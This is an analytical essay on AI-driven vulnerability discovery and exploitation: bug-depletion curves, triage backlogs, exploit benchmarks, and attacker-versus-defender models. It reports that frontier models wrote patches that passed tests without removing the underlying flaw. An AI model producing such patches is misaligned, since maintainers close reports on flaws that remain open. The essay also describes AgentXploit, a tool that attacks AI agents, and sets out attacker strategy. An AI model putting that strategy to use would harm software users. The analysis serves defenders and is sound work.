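*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the rise, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Epoch AI concludes that older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if as much had been spent on running them.

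UltraFuzz's path counts and the findings from repeated Luna scans both grew roughly as a power law with an exponent near 0.3. On such a curve, finding 3.6 times as many bugs with the same searcher takes about 70 times the effort. Organisations that had previously spent little on AI search could quite possibly have increased their effort that much, so the spike doesn't prove that the model is better at finding bugs.

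Firefox provides a closer comparison, because the target stayed roughly the same. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had already searched much of this code, so the new model's finds were not just the easiest bugs in an unsearched program. Again, the published figures don't include what Mozilla spent on each search, but more than 100 developers worked on hardening the browser. Epoch AI adds that, by Mozilla's account, Mythos Preview found no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

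One test did hold the targets constant. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic ran several models on roughly 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz projects. The best earlier models each took full control of a program once, and Mythos Preview did so ten times. This is a clear sign of progress in writing exploits and fits Epoch AI's view that the model improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

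Outsiders can check little of this. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details, and disputes that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic says that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason to hide the flaws, but the company could still publish the number of runs and tokens used on each project.

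VulnCheck is more dismissive. It has traced 442 entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026, and knows of only two that attackers have used. The count of 442 is a useful check on the headline numbers. The small number used by attackers is weak evidence that the flaws don't matter, because reporting flaws privately and waiting for a fix is supposed to stop attackers from using them.

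### Do programs run out of bugs?

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers debated whether finding bugs depletes the supply of vulnerabilities. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several products as they aged, and found no clear sign that the supply was shrinking. If it isn't shrinking, Rescorla argued, each fix does little for security, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw among so many.

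In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter separated old code from new by tracing vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 62% had been present at the start of the period. Reports of the old vulnerabilities declined slowly, and half of those vulnerabilities survived for at least 2.6 years. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was already in OpenBSD during the study, so the decline reflected what people could find at the time.

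The 2026 records show the supply of findable bugs running low in some cases but not in others. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview was available. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false ones. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could.

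A later scan found a little more. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its models' reports directly to projects that sign up. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers confirmed six of the 34 public reports on curl, all of low severity. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine. Curl seems close to saturation for this kind of search, at least for serious flaws.

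*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the opposite experience with radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. After years of fuzzing and other automated checks, radare2's maintainer, pancake, had fixed all the bugs that came from early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. OSS Scanner then sent 372 reports, with inputs that reproduced the faults, and pancake could not spot a false one.

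Several differences between the projects could explain the contrast. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, while radare2 has over a million lines of code and is maintained mainly by one person as a hobby. The second search of radare2 also used another company's model and search software. Its prompt, which pancake had prepared with an AI model, is credited by pancake with some of the more obscure finds. Some of the reports may concern code added since the first search. Still, 372 new reports after a thorough clean-up suggest that the earlier search had run out of bugs it could find while others remained in the program.

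Another way to look for depletion is to track how often searchers find the same bug. Even with thousands of searchers, this will be rare if the supply of bugs is practically endless, but it will happen more often as they use up the bugs within their reach. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is rising, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Because of this, from January 2027 the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious vulnerabilities it has reported.

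Anthropic gives no duplicate rate, but its public ledger of findings allows a rough estimate. VulnCheck counted two findings marked as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. It divides the duplicates by all the candidates and gets 4.4%, which is probably the wrong comparison because most candidates have never appeared in the ledger. The 1,670 duplicates are about 23% of the 7,349 findings that have appeared there.

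A jump from two to 1,670 in eight weeks looks more like delayed record-keeping than a sudden rise in rediscovery, and some duplicates may be two Claude runs reporting the same bug. Rediscovery also rises because more people are searching. But if the true figure is close to a fifth, searchers with similar models are now competing for many of the same bugs. That would fit the evidence that AI models share blind spots, and it is compatible with the low overlap on V8, where the two searchers use completely different methods.

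### The queue for triage and repair

A reported flaw becomes a fixed one only after someone has checked it, judged its severity, written a patch and tested that the patch breaks nothing else. The checking is called triage. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) shows how far its open-source findings had got by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
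| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 94% of the reviewed findings were valid, so false alarms are not the main problem. This figure probably doesn't apply to all the candidates, because the reviewers prioritize the most serious ones. It also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer may never consider worth fixing. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 3,225 had no outside review and may include false positives.

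Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company checked about 6,000 findings by hand over six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the unreviewed candidates from early November would take more than two years, even leaving out those already sent to maintainers and assuming no new ones arrive.

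If reviewers can check only 1,000 findings a month, a search that produces 20,000 candidates a month leads to about the same number of confirmed bugs as one that produces 2,000. The larger search still has some value, because reviewers can choose the most dangerous-looking findings from a longer list. But most of what the extra copies find waits for review, and the longer it waits, the more likely someone else is to find it too.

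OSS Scanner sends reports directly to maintainers, which removes the wait before they receive them but adds to their backlog. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as suitable for projects that can already keep up with serious vulnerability reports. The radare2 project's rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours. With 372 reports, its single maintainer would have less than four minutes for each. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

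The count of 629 patches is uncertain. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's figure is broader because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. On either count, most of the reported vulnerabilities were still open in early November, though many of the reports were only weeks old.

OSS-Fuzz did much better in its first years. Developers fixed 78% of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues' data, in a median of 5.3 days. However, those projects had chosen to take part, and the totals include bugs that developers had years to fix. The bugs still unfixed had been open for a median of 437 days. Developers rarely fixed bugs they could not reliably reproduce, which is one reason a working test case makes an AI agent's report much more useful.

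AI can speed up repair as well as search, though its repairs have been less reliable so far. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for companies, the tool's users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers. This count doesn't measure how many of the patches fully work.

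In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying the prompts and the amount of feedback. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few did. The models often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Six difficult cases can't show how well AI patches ordinary bugs, and both models are now several months old. But a patch that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open is worse than a slow one, because the maintainer closes the report and stops working on the flaw.

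## What the curves imply for thousands of AI copies searching for exploits

Böhme and Falk's results suggest that running ten thousand copies of a capable model, which anyone with enough money can do, is less alarming than it sounds. In its strongest form, the argument is that some bugs are vastly harder to find than others, so a search soon uses up the easy ones and then needs a multiple of its past effort to find each new one. Copies of one model share its blind spots and mostly find the same bugs. They find those bugs sooner, but the developers can run the same model first and fix whatever it finds. On this argument, an attacker is left with bugs that a larger search has already missed, and must still turn one into an exploit. Each step of that long job depends on the one before, so many copies can't finish it faster than one.

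This argument holds only if returns are logarithmic, the copies are interchangeable, the defender searches first and harder, and extra copies don't help with writing exploits. Each condition is true in only some cases.

### Rare bugs and serial steps

A tail of rare bugs limits how many bugs the extra copies find, but not how quickly they find a particular one. If one agent would need 10,000 days on average to find a certain bug, 10,000 copies would need about a day.

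Extra copies don't speed up steps that must be done in order. If an exploit takes five such steps of an hour each, ten thousand copies need five hours, the same as one copy. But they can improve the chance that at least one finishes.

Suppose a run has five steps, each step works half the time, and a failed step ends the run. One run has a 1 in 32 chance of completing all five. With ten separate copies, the chance that at least one finishes is 27%, and with a hundred it is 96%. If the ten copies pause after each step and all continue from whichever result worked, the chance rises to 99.5%, because the group gets stuck only when all ten fail at the same step. But if the model can't do one of the steps, the chance is zero however many copies run.

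When extra copies stop producing results, more runs will still find some bugs eventually if the remaining ones are just rare. But if the model can't complete a necessary step, the attacker needs a longer run or a better model.

### Ten thousand copies on one program or on many

Suppose one run of an agent finds 20 bugs in a program and each doubling of the number of runs adds 10. Ten thousand copies are log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 doublings, so together they find

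20 + 10 × 13.3 ≈ 153 bugs.

When 10,000 copies search the same program, the first finds 20 bugs and the other 9,999 find 133 between them. Finding one more bug would then take about 700 more copies. If each copy searches a different program instead, and the programs are similar, they find 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 bugs.

The figure of 153 depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under a power law with s = 0.5, ten thousand copies find 20 × √10,000 = 2,000 bugs, and finding one more bug takes only ten more copies. Yet the two curves are almost the same at the start. Two copies find 30 bugs on the logarithmic curve and 28 on the power-law curve, and four copies find 40 on both.

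Repeated AI runs don't settle which is closer. Ten scans of Pillow gave a roughly logarithmic curve. Ten scans with GPT-5.6 Luna gave a power law with an exponent of about 0.29, and an exponent of 0.3 would make the total in this example 317. Both experiments covered a little over three doublings in the number of scans, while this example covers thirteen.

There may also be bugs that no copy can find. Suppose the program has 200 bugs and the agent cannot find 80 of them. Both curves then stop at 120. The power-law search reaches that limit with about 36 copies and the logarithmic one with about 1,000, although real curves would flatten gradually before reaching it. Either way, at least 9,000 of the ten thousand copies find nothing new.

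An attacker can also choose something between one program and ten thousand:

| Programs searched | Copies on each | Bugs, logarithmic returns | Bugs, power-law returns (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 153 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 8,600 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for an intruder trying to get into one particular company. The company may well use a hundred programs that handle outside data, and a flaw in any of them could let the intruder in. So even an attacker with a single victim can often spread the search across many programs.

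Assuming the programs are similar is generous, because Nikolić and Jain's fuzzers found bugs in only about 12% of the Ubuntu programs they tried. At that rate, ten thousand copies searching ten thousand programs would find about 24,000 bugs, still more than 150 times the logarithmic total for one program.

Exponential costs can still be affordable. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost about $20 a run. At that price, the ten thousand copies cost $200,000, and the next bug on the logarithmic curve costs another $14,000. That is far more than the dollar per bug for the first copy, but many governments and criminal groups could pay it.

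### When one flaw is enough

Counting bugs is the natural measure for a developer, who wants to fix all of them. An attacker may need only one.

Suppose a program contains a single flaw that would give an attacker control, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Ten copies have a 1% chance of success, a hundred about 10% and a thousand 63%, so returns hardly diminish until success is likely. Böhme and Falk say that their first law doesn't hold when only one bug is left to find, or when all the bugs are equally likely.

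Running more copies also saves time. If each run takes a day, a single agent would need nearly three years on average to find this flaw. By then the developers may have rewritten the code, or someone else may have reported the flaw. A thousand copies would probably find it within a day or two, which can let an attacker exploit it before it disappears.

### How exploit writing scales

The attacker still has to turn the bug into an exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment in which AI agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. The post concludes that a group's capacity for attack will soon depend on how many tokens it can process over time rather than how many hackers it employs. If so, larger token budgets should produce more exploits, which two benchmarks partly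 test.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the agent received an input that triggered it and had to extend that input into an exploit that ran code without permission. With two hours per vulnerability and common protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

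The researchers then gave two of the models six hours, and the benefit of the extra time depended on the model. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress in the remaining five and a half hours. Mythos Preview gained quickly for the first hour and was still adding exploits well after the second hour, with no clear plateau.

The published overlaps also allow a rough comparison between running longer and adding different models. At the two-hour limit, all seven models together exploited 190 of the vulnerabilities, 33 more than Mythos Preview alone. The six-hour runs added another 49, for a combined total of 239. Most of these 49 must have come from Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.6 had stalled. However, the longer runs were also second attempts, so some of the 49 may be due to luck rather than the extra time.

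These counts leave out successes that would still be useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code in 226 cases, but the benchmark excludes 69 of them because the model used a different flaw from the one assigned.

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, tested what repeated attempts add. Their agents received two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a security fix, with no source code. The agent had to trigger the flaw that the fix removed, and also break into a service running the old version. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and broke in in 20, at an average cost of $28 per task. The researchers ran it three times on 20 of the tasks:

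| Runs | Flaw triggered | Program exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 25.0% |

Wijayadi and colleagues describe exploitation as a chain of dependent steps and conclude, correctly, that repetition doesn't remove the bottleneck, since three runs still failed on three-quarters of the programs. But in relative terms, repetition helped more with exploiting flaws than with triggering them, because when success is rare, a second run seldom repeats what the first achieved. Three runs exploited more than twice as many programs as one run and triggered about a third more flaws.

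The percentages imply that over three runs, the agent exploited three of the 20 programs once, two programs twice and the other fifteen never. It might exploit some of those fifteen on a tenth attempt and others not at all. Three runs are too few to tell which, so nobody can project this curve to a thousand copies.

More reasoning within a run also made a large difference. On 20 tasks, Codex exploited five programs at the highest reasoning setting and none with reasoning switched off. The average cost per task was $31.42 with the highest setting and $2.33 without reasoning, so one run at the highest setting costs about as much as thirteen without reasoning. Those thirteen runs may still be less effective, because repeated attempts don't help if the agent has no chance of completing a necessary step without reasoning. The researchers didn't test this.

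The gains from larger budgets can also diminish quickly. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that looks for ways to attack AI agents and then carries out the attacks in a test environment. Codex, the baseline, succeeded 38.4% of the time with its standard token budget, 45.8% with four times that budget, and 46.3% with a budget matching AgentXploit's. AgentXploit succeeded 59.3% of the time. In one AgentXploit run, 20 of the 29 failures came from not finding the way in and nine from failing to exploit it, so writing the exploit is not always the harder part.

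Standard protections stop many of these exploits. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful cases with protections switched on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that agents make protections that are tedious to bypass useless, because they can keep improving an exploit step by step. Wang and colleagues' results don't support a claim that strong, but they don't show that the protections are reliable either.

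The drop also makes the protections look more effective than they are. Wijayadi and colleagues retested the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, with standard protections added, and Codex exploited only two. But in the three-run test, when one run had exploited a program, another run did so only 29% of the time. At that rate, Codex would have repeated only about six of its 20 exploits even without the protections. The 29% is a rough estimate because it comes from five programs, but some failures are to be expected whenever researchers retest only past successes.

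### The race with a defender

Developers also run these tools, and an attacker benefits only from flaws that are still open. Suppose a defender has spent an effort of m on a search tool and fixed everything it found. An attacker now spends n on the same tool, starting afresh. As in the corrected example of Google and the attacker, the attacker's new finds are, on average, as many as the defender would have made by adding n to its own search. If each doubling of effort finds A new bugs, the expected number is

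A · log₂(1 + n/m).

For A = 10, this gives:

| Attacker's effort compared with the defender's | Expected bugs the defender missed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 35 | practically certain |
| equal | 10 | practically certain |
| one tenth | 1.4 | 75% |
| one hundredth | 0.14 | 13% |
| one ten-thousandth | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

A defender who searches ten times as much as the attacker is still more likely than not to have missed something. Searching a hundred times as much makes the program fairly safe from that attacker, at least for this kind of search.

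In the lower rows, where the attacker is far behind the defender, extra copies bring the attacker nearly proportional returns, although from a very low starting point. Going from a hundredth of the defender's effort to a tenth multiplies the expected finds by almost ten. The attacker's curve flattens only once n approaches m. The argument that copies add little therefore has a serious gap, because it applies a curve that describes one searcher's total to what a second searcher can add.

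The formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so if AI becomes a hundred times cheaper and both sides run a hundred times as many copies, the attacker's expected finds don't change. This holds only for logarithmic returns. On the power-law curve from the worked example, an attacker with 100 copies finds about 31 bugs missed by a defender with 1,000. If both have a hundred times as many copies, the number rises to about 309. If the tool instead runs out of bugs it can find, the number falls towards zero. Cheaper searching for everyone can therefore favour the attacker, the defender or neither, depending on how many very rare bugs the program has.

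### Anderson's equally rare bugs

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a much gloomier example. An operating system has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who defends the system, can test for 10 million. With a million bugs to find, testing turns one up every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds one in the first year.

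According to Anderson, Brian, the defender, finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found the one that Paddy, the attacker, found. But at the example's rate of one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian would find only 10,000 bugs in his ten million hours, or 1% of the total. A defender with 10,000 times the attacker's effort would therefore miss about 99% of what the attacker finds, rather than 90%.

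With logarithmic returns and A = 10, the same advantage would leave the attacker with an average of 0.0014 bugs. The results differ so much because the bugs' probabilities are spread differently. Anderson's program has no easy bugs, so Brian removes a random 1% of the bugs and barely changes Paddy's chances of finding one. When bugs vary widely in rarity, the defender's search first removes the ones that a weaker attacker would be most likely to find. In that case, diminishing returns are a good sign for a defender who is ahead. A defender whose finds still rise in proportion to effort has reason to worry, because many more bugs of the same kind must remain.

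The Luna scans were closer to the first situation than to Anderson's. The fitted model implies that if a defender had run nine of those scans and an attacker one, about 11% of the attacker's findings would have been new, compared with Anderson's 99%. The attacker would still have had almost 300 new findings to sort through, some of them false.

Anderson considers three possible solutions for the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find a useful one each year. Recruiting them was something of an obstacle in 2001, but running 100 copies of a model is cheap. Second, a single change might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler could for one common type of memory error. Third, developers could make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs. The second and third solutions seem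 more promising now, because they help against an attacker with any number of copies.

### Different tools and slow patches

The formula also assumes that both sides use the same tool. Suppose the first run finds 20 bugs and each doubling of the number of runs adds 10. If the attacker runs 1,000 copies and the defender has run 10,000, the attacker finds about 120 bugs, of which the defender has missed 1.4. Now suppose that the defender's tool can't find a quarter of the bugs that the attacker's tool can. (On V8, roughly 60% of the vulnerabilities could be found by both Fuzzilli and Big Sleep. If the rest were divided equally between them, each tool would miss a quarter of what the other can find.) About 30 of the attacker's bugs then come from that quarter, which the defender can't find however many copies of its own tool it runs, and the number of bugs the defender has missed rises from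 1.4 to 31.

The same model can perform very differently depending on the system around it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested a very small language model on a program with nine planted flaws. It found all nine inside a pipeline with hand-written search rules, prepared test inputs and memory checks. Without those parts, it couldn't produce a crash for any of them, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

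The same paper describes a search by AgentFlow, a system that keeps revising the instructions and tools around its model. With an open-weight model and 192 graphics processors running for seven days, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. That is about 3,200 processor-hours per flaw. A search like this spends part of its computing on improving the method, so its copies don't all repeat the same run. A discovery curve measured by repeating a fixed agent would probably underestimate what such a search can find.

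Slow patching can matter even more than a different tool. In the example where both sides use the same tool, the defender knows about 118 of the attacker's 120 bugs. If a tenth of those are still unpatched on the victim's computers, the attacker can use 12 bugs from the defender's list and only 1.4 new ones.

Lohn and Jackson model this delay using older data, in which about half of all systems install a patch within 100 days. For vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists, they estimate that the share of systems open to a working exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly would lower these figures only a little, because most of the delay comes from installing them. At the model's rate of installation, 68% of systems still lack a patch 55 days after its release, compared with 15% if installation were five times faster.

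A patch can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong. In a small test by Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex exploited two of 20 programs when it had only the old version and five when it also had the patched one. In their main experiment, 17 of the 26 successful attacks drew directly on the difference between the two versions. Codex took about two hours per task, while in Lohn and Jackson's model 99% of systems still don't have a patch a day after it comes out.

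Copies are well suited to this kind of attack because each security update is a separate small target with a flaw known to be there, so a thousand copies can work on a thousand updates without duplicating each other's work. Returns begin to diminish only when the updates run out. The benchmark doesn't show how often this would work in practice, because its attacks were against old vulnerabilities in test systems, and most of them failed.

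### "Given enough agents"

The opposing view turns an old saying about open-source software into a prediction. The saying, known as Linus's law after the creator of Linux, is that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, meaning that someone will find each of them easy. In February 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote the same of agents. Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow* (2026) gives the reasons. Agents don't get tired, anyone can start many of them, and reruns with better models and tools will keep finding more. It cites Anthropic's test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, in which Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (The test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser.)

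*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes the related argument that the scarcity of elite researchers' attention used to protect most software, and that language models make this kind of attention almost free. Finding vulnerabilities largely means recognising known kinds of bug and working out whether an attacker can reach them, and language models are good at both. *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* (2026), written from a programmer's point of view, says that agents find basically as many bugs in a complex system as one asks for, and that the main burden is fixing them.

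However, "enough" may be a very large number. Finding a bug that lies twenty doublings beyond the first run takes about a million runs, and if the agent has no chance of finding it, more runs won't help. The Firefox result doesn't support the slogan either, because the improvement came from a new model. Matching it with Opus 4.6 would have taken about ninety times as many attempts, even at a constant success rate. The later search of curl found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which suggests that code can have many ordinary bugs without having many exploitable ones.

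However, this reply is about the shape of the curve, while much of the opposing case is about its level. If a new model made every bug a hundred times easier to find at the same price, a well-searched program that yields 10 bugs per doubling of search effort would see a one-time gain of about 66 bugs. It would also become worthwhile to search thousands of programs that no expert ever had time to examine, and diminishing returns on the first program don't make bugs in those programs any harder to find.

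If all bugs were shallow, defenders would arguably gain the most. PentesterLab (2026) agrees with Firefox's opinion that "the zero-days are numbered" (zero-days are flaws that the developers don't yet know about). If enough agents can find every flaw in a browser, its developers can run them and fix what they find. An attacker who arrives later depends on the rare bugs that those agents missed.

Embrace The Red's forecast is more modest than its title suggests. It expects existing attackers to find flaws faster, turn them into attacks faster and run more operations at once. It doesn't expect the number of attackers to rise in proportion to the number of flaws, because most people don't want to be criminals. It sees installing patches as the biggest problem for defenders. This is all compatible with steeply diminishing returns on any single program.

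### When a flattening curve means limited danger

The curve is reassuring for a program that developers have already searched heavily with the same kind of tool an attacker would use, provided they have fixed the bugs they found and users have installed the fixes. If doubling that search would find one more bug, an attacker with a hundredth of the developers' effort can expect to find 0.014 bugs, and any bug found may not be exploitable. Even with ten times as many copies, the attacker would probably still fail.

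That reassurance doesn't extend to the victim's other software. If an organisation has one thoroughly searched browser and a hundred neglected programs, its exposure depends mostly on the neglected programs. The curve is also little help when the attacker has a different tool, or when the flaw is public and a patch is available but not yet installed.

The implications of a curve also depend on who measured it and with what resources. Developers can count their own runs, but they can't see an attacker's budget, so a claim that it is a hundred times smaller than theirs is usually a guess. A criminal group probably has a far smaller budget for searching a browser than the company that makes it, such as Google, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may have a smaller budget than almost any attacker.

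A flat curve can also become outdated when a new model arrives. Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many of the ExploitGym vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6, although anyone who had tested only Opus 4.6 could reasonably have concluded that more computing was pointless.
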